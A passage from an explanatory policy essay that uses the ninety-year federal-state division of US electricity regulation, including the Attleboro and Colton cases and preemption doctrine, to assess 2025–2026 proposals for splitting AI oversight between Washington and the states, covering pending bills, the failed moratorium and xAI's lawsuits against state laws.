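# Dividing AI Oversight Between Federal and State Governments: Lessons from Electricity Regulation

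## How electricity is divided between Washington and the states, and who regulates AI now

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent federal agency, regulates the transmission of electricity between states and wholesale sales, in which the buyer will resell the power. State utility commissions regulate retail sales to the homes and businesses that use the power, and the local wires that deliver it. Congress set this division in the Federal Power Act of 1935, and regulators, companies and courts have argued over its exact boundary ever since.

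Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would divide AI regulation in a similar way. Washington would regulate how companies develop AI models, and the states would continue to regulate how people and businesses use them. Anyone drafting or judging such a division can draw on ninety years of experience with electricity, provided the two industries are alike in the ways that matter. Telling whether they are takes some knowledge of how each industry works and how federal law displaces state law.

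### From the power plant to the customer

Suppose a gas-fired plant in Pennsylvania generates one kilowatt-hour, about enough to run a dishwasher once, and a household in New Jersey uses it.

Most authority over the plant itself belongs to the state. The Federal Power Act gives FERC no authority over generating facilities except where Congress has specifically provided otherwise, so Pennsylvania and its local governments decide whether and where the owner may build. No federal regulator decides whether Pennsylvania needs another gas plant. However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, FERC licenses most hydroelectric dams that the federal government does not own, and federal air-pollution rules apply to any plant that burns fuel.

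The owner then sells the kilowatt-hour to a company that will resell it. This is a wholesale sale, which FERC regulates. The Congressional Research Service's legal history *Federalism and the Electricity Markets* (2025) describes FERC's powers over such sales. Under section 205 of the Act, sellers must file their rates with FERC, and the rates must be "just and reasonable". Under section 206, FERC may, on a complaint or on its own initiative, find an existing rate unreasonable or unduly discriminatory and set a new one. In the early years this largely meant reviewing the prices in filed contracts. Today, in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and much of the rest of the country, a not-for-profit regional transmission organization runs auctions in which plants compete to supply power, and FERC focuses more on the auction rules than on each resulting price.

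The power reaches New Jersey over high-voltage transmission lines, and FERC and the states divide authority over this stage. FERC regulates what the line's owner charges and whom it must serve. Its Order No. 888, issued in 1996, requires utilities to open their lines to competing generators and sellers. The states decide where the lines go, so a company that wants to run a new line across three states generally needs permission from all three. FERC can step in only under a limited "backstop" power that Congress created in 2005 and widened in 2021.

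Near the household, a substation lowers the voltage and the power enters the local distribution network, the poles and wires along the street. The Act also leaves this network to the states. New Jersey's utility commission oversees it and approves what the utility charges the household. But when a utility has paid a wholesale price that FERC approved, the state commission generally has to let it recover the cost from its customers. Otherwise, federal influence over the retail stage is mostly limited to a 1978 statute that requires state commissions to consider a list of federal standards, such as prices that vary with the time of day, but allows them to reject those standards.

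FERC does not regulate wholesale electricity prices in Alaska, Hawaii or most of Texas, which runs on a grid with only slight connections to its neighbors. City-owned utilities, federal power agencies and many rural cooperatives are also exempt from most of FERC's rate regulation.

Whether FERC or a state regulates the price of electricity depends on whether the sale is wholesale or retail. If the Pennsylvania plant sells a kilowatt-hour to a utility, FERC has authority over the price; if a supplier sells the same kilowatt-hour to a hospital for its own use, the state does. For transmission, the Supreme Court looked instead at the physical grid. In *New York v. FERC* (2002), it accepted FERC's authority even over transmission to retail customers when the utility sells that transmission separately, citing "the nature of the national grid", on which current from many plants and states mixes.

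### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, including the power to regulate commerce among the states. States don't need a listed power to act because they hold the police power, a general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. This is the power that lets a state require a license to practice medicine, for example. A state that wants to regulate chatbots is therefore presumed to have the authority to do so. Congress has to rely on one of its listed powers, although for AI the commerce power would very probably be enough. The Congressional Research Service similarly concluded that the electric grid is now so interconnected that Congress could almost certainly regulate all of it, including retail service. Congress chose the 1935 division between federal and state authority over electricity and can change it.

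When a valid federal law and a state law collide, the federal law prevails. This is preemption, and it comes in several kinds.

In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that federal law displaces state law, as it did in 1978 when it barred states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. The FRONTIER Act, the current House bill on AI, would also preempt state law expressly. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the bill would forbid states to impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas the federal law would cover.

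Field preemption does not require such a clause. Judges infer that Congress left the states no room when federal regulation is complete enough. In 2016 the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland program that guaranteed a new power plant a price different from the wholesale auction price, although the Federal Power Act does not mention such programs.

Conflict preemption arises when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue makers of generic drugs under state law for failing to strengthen a warning label, because federal rules required the label to match that of the brand-name drug.

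The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has tried to apply this last idea to AI. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override state statutes such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. One weakness in the FTC's theory is that a state law has to conflict with some federal rule, and Congress has passed no general AI statute. The FTC therefore has to rely on its old and very broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

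The president can tell the Justice Department to sue a state, but an executive order does not itself displace the state's law. A federal regulation can displace state law only if Congress gave the agency the power to make that regulation.

Even where Congress has not acted, the dormant Commerce Clause limits what states can do. Courts have drawn this rule from the Constitution's grant of power over interstate commerce, and it bars states from discriminating against that commerce or burdening it unduly. In the classic example, a Rhode Island company sold power under contract to a company in Attleboro, Massachusetts, and Rhode Island's commission replaced the contract price with one that it considered reasonable. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that this placed "a direct burden on interstate commerce". The Court said that neither state could regulate the sale and that only Congress could. Congress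 acted eight years later. The Court has since replaced the "direct burden" test with one that weighs a law's burden on interstate trade against its local benefits, so a state law with effects beyond the state's borders now stands a better chance of being upheld.

### From the training run to the consumer

AI products also reach the public through a chain of companies. Picture a homework tutor on a student's phone.

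The chain starts with the developer, the company that trains an AI model. The model is a set of billions or even trillions of numbers, called parameters. To train it, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through a program that adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs become useful. The developer then refines the model with sample answers and feedback, tests it, and decides whether to release it.

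A developer can release a model by selling access to it while keeping the parameters on its own computers. Customers' software then sends requests and receives answers without ever holding the model. The developer can instead publish the parameters for anyone to download, but it cannot take them back afterward. Developers also use models inside their own companies before any release, and a regulator whose authority began at release would have no authority over that use.

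Suppose next that an education-software firm buys access to the model. It writes standing instructions that make the model act as a patient tutor, connects it to a library of textbooks, adds a filter for material unsuitable for children, and builds an app around all of this. The result is an AI system, a product that contains a model and other components. The firm may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the firm's own data and so changing its parameters. The firm is the system's developer, and once it offers the tutor to schools it is also a deployer, a party that uses a system or offers it to others. A school district that gives the app to its students is a deployer too.

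The education firm's purchase of model access is a little like a wholesale sale, since one business sells to another that will sell onward. But a utility delivers the same electricity it bought, while the education firm's product may behave quite differently from the underlying model. One company may also fill every role, as OpenAI does by training models, selling access to them and running ChatGPT for the public.

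Federal drafters have not settled these terms. The bill text that Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) published in July gives "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence model" a single definition, borrowed from a 2020 statute that defines AI as a "machine-based system". It also counts spending on fine-tuning and modification as spending on AI development, so the education firm would be spending on development whenever it fine-tuned its tutor, even if it considered itself only a customer. The bill aims its main duties at large developers of the most advanced models, so a small firm would probably escape them. Still, Broadband Breakfast asks what a broad court reading of "developer" would mean for the state privacy and civil rights laws that the bill is meant to spare.

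No federal agency today has general authority over the training or release of AI models comparable to FERC's authority over wholesale electricity sales. The Commerce Department employs AI safety researchers, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who wants a mandatory testing program, said in September 2026 that the administration was already doing some testing informally. Older laws also apply to how companies use AI. An employer that screens applicants with software must obey anti-discrimination law, and a company that lies about its chatbot is subject to FTC enforcement.

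### Federal and state AI law in December 2026

Congress has passed narrow AI laws but no general one. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for instance, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. According to a March 2026 tracker by the law firm Steptoe, the Senate passed a bill in January that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, while a bill to ban deceptive AI media about federal candidates had only been introduced.

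California, Texas and Utah already have AI statutes in force, and by June 2026 Illinois had passed a safety bill for the most advanced models, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted. Six months after President Trump warned states not to regulate AI, they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Some of these laws bind model developers and others bind businesses that use the models, so the states now regulate on both sides of the line that the federal proposals would draw.

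Washington has tried repeatedly to override such laws:

- July 2025: the Senate strips a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- November 2025: Republicans circulate new language to block state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported.
- December 2025: the block stays out of the annual defense bill, according to the news report *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.
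- December 11, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.
- March 20, 2026: the White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- June 2026: Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, release a draft Great American AI Act with a three-year preemption of state laws, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
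- July 1, 2026: the FTC votes 2 to 0 to seek comment on its preemption statement.
- July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan follow their draft with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

In September 2026, Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, were negotiating a bill on the most advanced AI models with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators might introduce it the following week. A day later Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered the bill the most likely route to action that year but expected its path to be difficult.

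The senators had published no text, so outsiders knew the terms mainly from a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Under the draft, developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could contest the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not agreed on how strong the blocking power should be or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

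Preemption was part of that dispute. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was outside the negotiations. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that she opposed displacing state law if the federal standard was too weak, and that she wanted independent testing. Her position leaves room for a bargain in which the states give up more authority as the federal government takes on more. Republican leaders showed little enthusiasm for a larger federal role. Trump called the issue a "hoax" on social media, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote.

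By September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone. Two weeks later, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the Senate talks on AI safety were at a standstill. Cruz told them that any markup, when a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

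Congress has not agreed on which agency would do for AI what FERC does for electricity. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would make the Commerce Department responsible for AI safety. Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced models. A bill from Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown.

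Most of Congress's AI work in the lame-duck session has concerned chips. The annual defense bill attracts stalled proposals because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have cleared three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment for inclusion in this year's bill, and it does not mention state AI laws. The leaders had not released the package as of December 4, so it could still include a clause preempting state AI laws, but no sign of one has emerged.

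Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027, so they will write the next bill. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, though they think the new Congress could produce a federal standard. The president could veto such a standard, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward lighter rules.

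Trahan has meanwhile changed her position on state laws. On November 19 she published a new outline of her bill that calls for "floor preemption," under which the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. This addresses the complaint of Democrats and safety advocates who disliked the preemption in the July version. The change makes the bill easier for a Democratic House to pass but probably harder for Trump to sign, because it would leave in place many of the strict state laws that his executive order was meant to attack.

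## Checking whether a federal law is needed

The sponsors of these bills all assume that AI needs some federal law. In 1935 Congress had a specific reason to pass one for electricity. The Supreme Court's 1927 ruling on the Rhode Island contract had left interstate wholesale sales without a regulator. Someone drafting an AI law can look for a similar gap, an activity that the states have no power to regulate. Such a gap would make a very strong case for federal action. Without one, supporters need other reasons, and Congress has to take care not to create a gap itself.

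### The contract that neither state could regulate

The facts come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Public Utilities Commission of Rhode Island v. Attleboro Steam & Electric Company* (1927). In 1917 the Narragansett Electric Lighting Company of Rhode Island agreed to sell the Attleboro company, in Massachusetts, all the electricity it needed for twenty years at a set basic rate. Narragansett delivered the electricity at the state line, and Attleboro carried it to its own station and sold it to local customers. The Rhode Island commission approved the special rate. Attleboro then dismantled its generating plant, which left it dependent on one supplier.

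In April 1921, Narragansett filed a higher rate with the commission. Under it, Attleboro would pay the full cost of its supply, plus an 8 percent dividend on the share of the plant that served it and a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. The commission consented three weeks later. Narragansett threatened to cut off the power if Attleboro didn't pay, and Attleboro sued. In *Attleboro Steam & Elec. Co. v. Narragansett Elec. Lighting Co* (1924), the U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island sided with Attleboro because the commission had never properly found the old rate unreasonable. The judge also noted that Narragansett had told the commission from the start to expect low returns in the early years and profits later.

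Narragansett tried again in 1924 with a rate for lighting companies that bought more than a minimum quantity, which applied only to Attleboro. This time the commission held a hearing. It found that generating costs had risen, that Narragansett was losing money on Attleboro while earning a fair return on everyone else, and that the contract was keeping the company from doing its full duty to its other customers. It ordered the increase. The Supreme Court's opinion does not give either rate in cents, but it reports that Narragansett had 71,554 customers in 1923 and that only about one thirty-fifth of its output went to Attleboro.

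Rhode Island defended the order as a local measure, arguing that if Narragansett kept losing money on Attleboro, its Rhode Island customers would end up with higher bills or worse service. The Court compared two earlier natural gas cases. It had let New York set the price that a company piping gas from Pennsylvania charged households in a New York city, because supplying households was a local business. But it had stopped Missouri from setting the price at which a pipeline company sold gas to local distributors, because that sale was part of an interstate business. The Court found that the Attleboro sale was like the one in the Missouri case, so Rhode Island's order placed a direct burden on interstate commerce and was invalid "regardless of its purpose".

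Massachusetts could not regulate the rate either, because the Missouri case had already barred the state that receives the energy from doing so. The Court now explained why the same rule applied to the sending state. If Rhode Island could raise the rate to help Narragansett's customers, Massachusetts could cut it to help Attleboro's, and one contract would be subject to two opposite orders. The Court said that the interest in the price was national and that any regulation would have to come from Congress.

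Justice Louis Brandeis dissented alone. He thought the problem was essentially local because Attleboro took less than 3 percent of Narragansett's power and the commission was only preventing discrimination against other customers. Congress had passed no law on the subject, and he did not think its inaction meant the utility had to go unregulated. The Court's doctrine has since moved considerably closer to his view.

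For eight years after the ruling, no government could set the price of a sale like this one. The Federal Power Act gave that job to the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor. Congress declared in the Act that federal regulation would extend "only to those matters which are not subject to regulation by the States". The Act went somewhat further than that. As the Court observed in *New York v. FERC*, it also gave the commission authority over some wholesale sales that states had previously been able to regulate. Still, the Act started from a short list of things that a court had said states could not do.

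### Whether the Constitution keeps states from regulating AI

A state that regulates AI today no longer faces the "direct burden" test that defeated Rhode Island. The balancing test that replaced it comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under that test, a law that treats local and out-of-state business alike survives unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. In *Pike*, an Arizona official had ordered a cantaloupe grower to pack its melons in Arizona so that the boxes would carry the state's name. The Court struck down the order, which would have required the grower, then packing in California, to build a plant costing about $200,000.

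In 1983 the Court applied this newer approach to electricity. An Arkansas cooperative objected when the state commission claimed authority over its wholesale prices. The cooperative belonged to a group that the federal commission had decided not to regulate. Under the Court's 1927 reasoning, the cooperative might have won, but the Court upheld the state's authority and declined to treat the line between wholesale and retail as a constitutional rule. Under that approach, Rhode Island would have had a decent chance of keeping its order in 1927, although the Massachusetts problem would have remained.

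*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) gave states even more room. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork and import nearly all of it, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers conceded that the law did not favor California farms, but argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business in other states. The Court rejected this, noting that many ordinary state laws have such effects. The producers also argued that the burden was excessive under *Pike*, and lost that argument 5 to 4.

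On the second vote, three Justices in the majority thought judges could not weigh a farmer's costs against a voter's moral objection to cruelty. The other six would not give up the balancing test, and five Justices thought the producers had described a substantial burden. A future challenger could therefore win against a law that imposes a heavier burden and has a smaller local benefit. In a footnote, the Court also left in place an older objection to laws that directly regulate transactions between outsiders with no connection to the state.

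Under these rules, if students in Ohio use the homework tutor from the previous section, Ohio may set conditions on its sale there, even if the firm that built it is in Texas and the developer of the underlying model is in California. California may also regulate the developer, because it works there. Both states can act, whereas in 1927 neither state involved could. The company is therefore regulated, though it may find two sets of duties expensive.

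Developers have one argument that pork producers lacked. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, but a developer normally trains one model for everybody, so one state's rule about training affects the whole country. The argument is weaker for rules that a company can meet by changing the product around the model in one state, such as by adding a filter or a notice. If states ever lose the power to regulate some part of AI, it will most likely be training.

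### What the courts have ruled so far

xAI, the company that develops the Grok model, has made exactly this argument against Colorado. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, a case file with the full docket, the company sued the state's attorney general in April 2026 over the 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, raising claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause.

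In its complaint, xAI (2026) relies on the footnote in *Ross*. The law protects any Colorado resident, wherever that resident is. So if a health care company with no Colorado office uses Grok in a medical decision about a visiting Coloradan, xAI could be liable in Colorado for a transaction entirely outside the state. xAI also argues under *Pike* that complying might mean changing Grok nationwide or even retraining it, while the benefit is speculative because federal and state law already prohibit discrimination and the legislature cited no evidence that AI was causing any. To support its claim that AI needs a single national rule, xAI cites a 1999 decision of the federal appeals court that covers Colorado. That court compared the internet to railroads and highways when it struck down a New Mexico statute on online material harmful to minors.

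The 1999 decision is probably xAI's best authority, since trial judges in Colorado must follow their appeals court. If they extend it to AI, the states will return to something like Rhode Island's position. But the decision predates *Ross*, which makes broad claims about effects in other states hard to sustain. The argument about Coloradans visiting other states is narrower and stronger, and a legislature could answer it by limiting the law to decisions made in Colorado or about people who are there. Even if xAI won on this point, there would be no gap like the one in 1927, because the state where the medical decision was made could still regulate it.

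The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks after it began, with a different argument. The department, which has a task force under the December 2025 executive order to challenge such laws, argues that Colorado violates equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Equal protection and the First Amendment bind Congress as well as the states, so if a Colorado rule violates either, Congress could not validly enact the same rule nationally. Of xAI's claims, only those about interstate commerce and state borders give a reason to prefer a federal regulator.

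No judge has ruled on any of these arguments. On April 27 a magistrate judge temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing the law because both sides had agreed to the pause. The order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, and Colorado passed one. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) that the state repealed the 2024 law before it took effect and enacted a narrower one, which starts on January 1, 2027.

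xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to ask for an injunction. The state was still holding hearings on draft rules in late October, when Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the final version would not come out until shortly before the law took effect. A late December adoption would put xAI's deadline in late January. Under the April order, the attorney general cannot pursue violations that occur before the judge rules, or in the two weeks afterward. The new law will therefore begin without enforcement by the state.

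xAI has sued two other states and has not yet won a ruling against either. It challenged a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data, and a district judge refused to block the law. The company's appeal was pending in the spring, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The third suit concerns Minnesota's ban on technology that makes realistic nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge denied a temporary order on July 31 and an injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed. She did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, and the company has appealed.

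These are early rulings in cases brought by one company, so they do not settle how far states may go. But they give a drafter little reason to think that the Constitution bars states from regulating AI, as it had barred them from regulating wholesale electricity.

### How Congress could create a gap

The states' powers could shrink much faster if Congress displaced their laws without replacing them. This happened on a small scale in August 2025, when a federal judge struck down a California law that required large online platforms to deal with deceptive election deepfakes. He held that the law was displaced by Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 contains no rule about deepfakes.

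The moratorium of 2025 would have done this on a far larger scale. The House version, which passed 215 to 214 in May as part of a budget bill, would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, laws that treated AI like any other technology, and laws that carried criminal penalties. It came with no federal standard. A state could still have used its general fraud law against a dishonest chatbot company, but it could not have enforced a rule requiring developers to report dangerous incidents, and no federal agency had such a rule.

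A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority only if its provisions affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on broadband money, and later limited the condition to a new $500 million fund. States could keep their AI laws if they gave up the funds. On June 29 Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians, agreed to shorten the ban to five years. Their version also exempted laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. In the early hours of July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt her amendment removing the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

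The vote was less decisive than it looks, because Cruz himself voted for removal once his compromise had collapsed, then sought preemption by other means. It does show that a ban with no federal rules attached could not keep the support of even the party that proposed it. Later proposals have been narrower. For example, the three-year preemption in the June 2026 House draft covers state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

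Supporters of a moratorium can reasonably argue that it doesn't leave a gap, because a decision not to regulate can also be a national policy. The Court in the Attleboro case quoted an earlier opinion on the value of a "uniformity of governmental non-action". Congress has also made this choice before, in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred state taxes on internet access for three years without creating a federal one. Congress renewed the ban until it made it permanent. But the lack of a tax costs a state revenue, while the lack of a safety rule can expose people to harm, which the states could not remedy on their own until the moratorium ended.

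The Constitution also limits how Congress may write such a ban. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Court held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. A federal provision that displaces state law must therefore be "best read" as regulating private actors.

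In their Carnegie Endowment study *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) take this to mean that Congress cannot bar state laws in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme for the private companies in it. That reading is probably too strict. In *Murphy*, the Court approved of the 1978 airline statute, which barred state rules on fares while Washington was giving up most of its own. The Court reasoned that the statute's ban, although phrased as a command to the states, gives airlines a federal right to set fares without state interference. A moratorium could likewise be read as giving developers a right to build and sell AI free of special state rules.

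The House text only listed what states could not do, like the betting law in *Murphy*. No court ruled on the issue because the moratorium never became law. A more careful drafter could state the developers' right explicitly, which would make *Murphy* a much smaller obstacle. But *Murphy* does not guarantee that a federal statute will protect anyone, so if Congress wants the public to have a regulator after it displaces state law, it has to create one.

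### Other reasons for a federal law

Congress often acts where states have full power to regulate. Fu and Phillips-Robins studied how Congress had handled earlier technologies, from aircraft to genetically modified food, and found that it usually overrode state law for one of three purposes: to stop conflicting rules from dividing a national industry, to keep one state from setting policy for everyone, or to use expertise that only the federal government had. It normally replaced the state rules with a federal one, and it rarely barred states from a whole field. The major laws were mostly bipartisan and tended to come after state laws had begun to conflict but before those laws were deeply entrenched.

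The pattern is useful, but it comes from selected cases, and Congress acted in most of them. It cannot show how often Congress left conflicting state rules in place without much harm, so it is better evidence of what federal laws look like than of when one is needed.

Supporters of preemption most often cite conflicting state rules, which the December 2025 executive order calls "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". They argue that startups, unlike the largest companies, cannot afford fifty sets of lawyers, and that American developers will lose time to foreign rivals. The history of car emissions rules partly supports this argument. Automakers fought national standards when only California had limits, but asked for a federal rule after New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own. In 1967 Congress overrode state standards but let California seek a waiver,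 and manufacturers have had to deal with two standards ever since.

Fu and Phillips-Robins reply that differences between states are not enough to justify a federal law. Uniform rules make sense where an industry is national and large-scale production matters more than local choice. The two found that in AI, this applied mostly to building models, because a developer spends enormous sums up front and can then serve each extra customer cheaply. Yet most of the 107 AI laws that states passed in 2024 covered narrow uses. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated sexual images, and seventeen regulated AI in political advertising. The bills aimed at developers of the most advanced models had largely similar disclosure requirements.

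State legislatures have been active since that study appeared in September 2025, and companies can now point to real differences between state rules. On January 1, 2027, California and Colorado will both begin to regulate automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's rules apply only when software substantially replaces a human decision, while Colorado's can apply when it merely assists one. California exempts smaller businesses and Colorado does not. An employer operating in both states has more work to do, but it can comply with both by following the broader rule where they overlap. Both sets of rules govern the use of AI, so a federal law that covered only model development would leave these differences in place.

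Food labeling offers a good precedent for the concern that one state could set national policy. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a bill that barred such state laws and replaced them with a far weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the federal law worked because three conditions held: Vermont's rule was unusual, experts saw little scientific basis for it, and other states were close to copying it. When they wrote, Colorado's AI law arguably met the first two. Colorado has since narrowed that law, which suggests that an unpopular state rule may not always require a federal law to fix it. California is a harder case because so many leading developers are based there. The state can regulate them directly, and they are unlikely to build a separate model for users elsewhere.

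Of the reasons for a federal law, the need for federal expertise comes closest to the situation of 1927, because it concerns something the states cannot do well. Testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon takes rare specialists and, often, classified information. Congress centralized the regulation of drugs and nuclear reactors partly for similar reasons, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, which few states could match. The Commerce Department's AI center already studies the national security risks of models. States are better placed to oversee AI in areas such as housing and insurance, where they have long regulated local markets.

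Expertise justifies a federal role in AI oversight, but not necessarily a smaller role for the states. A federal agency could test models for weapons risks while California continued to require incident reports, with little interference between the two. Supporters of preemption should also be careful about citing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration as examples, because critics have long accused both of slowing innovation more than safety requires. If a single national regulator delays a model, the delay applies in every state.

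Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded in 2025 that overriding all state AI laws was probably unnecessary, and that Congress should start with model development, especially its national security risks and transparency. They advised Congress to move in steps and revisit the federal-state boundary later. The 2026 bills also mostly focus on model development, so it is important to know where development ends.

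## Choosing what the line runs along

Congress could end the federal role where model development ends, or it could draw the boundary by something else, such as company size or the kind of harm. In electricity regulation, the boundary between wholesale and retail sales has lasted since 1935 largely because a seller can usually tell which kind of sale it is making before any regulator gets involved.

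### What made wholesale a usable category

The Federal Power Act, in the section codified as *Declaration of policy; application of subchapter*, defines a wholesale sale as "a sale of electric energy to any person for resale". FERC regulates these sales when they are in interstate commerce. The section does not apply to "any other sale" of electricity, which leaves retail sales to the states. The definition does not depend on a sale's price, quantity or effect on the public.

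The definition is easy to apply because the companies already have the few facts a regulator needs. Meters record how much power changes hands, and contracts identify the buyer. Anyone can also see what the buyer does with the power. A city utility resells it to households, for example, while a hospital uses it to run its own scanners.

The Act's boundary for equipment is much harder to apply than its boundary for sales. FERC generally has no authority over facilities "used in local distribution", but no physical marker shows where long-distance transmission stops and local distribution starts. FERC's 1996 order on open access included a seven-factor test for telling them apart. Anyone drafting an AI law would do better with a boundary like the one for sales.

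### The Colton case

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the classic reading of that boundary in *Federal Power Commission v. Southern California Edison Co.* (1964), known as the Colton case. The city of Colton, California, bought all its electricity from Edison, used some for municipal purposes, and resold most of it to thousands of homes and businesses. California's commission had regulated the price for years. In 1958, after the commission approved a second increase, the city asked FERC's predecessor to take over. The federal commission agreed and ordered Edison to account for everything it had collected above the contract rate since July 1954.

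Edison objected, plausibly, that Congress had declared that federal regulation would extend only to matters the states could not regulate, and that no other state had much interest in what Colton paid. The seller, the city and the city's customers were all in California. Some of the power came from dams in Nevada and Arizona, but the Interior Department already controlled the first sale of that power. A federal appeals court therefore ruled for Edison. Its approach would have required judges to study each disputed sale and decide whether state regulation would harm the national interest.

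The Supreme Court reversed. It held that Congress had wanted "a bright line easily ascertained", one that people can apply without weighing the facts of each case. Federal authority covered every interstate wholesale sale that Congress had not exempted. California argued that only a trivial amount of out-of-state power reached Colton, but the Court replied that the amount did not matter. Congress had created an exemption for natural gas in 1954 but had let a similar proposal for electricity die in committee.

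The line was clear only about whether a sale was wholesale. The sale also had to be interstate, and to prove that, the federal commission's experts traced power from Hoover Dam hour by hour. The commission found that the dam's power had reached Colton in 596 of the 598 hours counted in late 1954 but in only 199 of 1,388 in 1957. Edison disputed the finding, and the Court called the evidence "in sharp conflict" before siding with the commission. The problem later faded as utilities connected their networks. In *New York v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court described power in most of the country as joining "a vast pool of energy" that constantly crosses state lines. The wholesale line became easier to use partly because the technology happened to change.

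### The utilities that made no wholesale sales

A utility that generates its own power and sells it directly to homes makes no sale for resale. Most utilities worked this way in 1935, charging customers a single "bundled" price for the electricity and its delivery. So the federal commission could set the price when Edison sold power to Colton, but not when Edison sold the same power to its own household customers.

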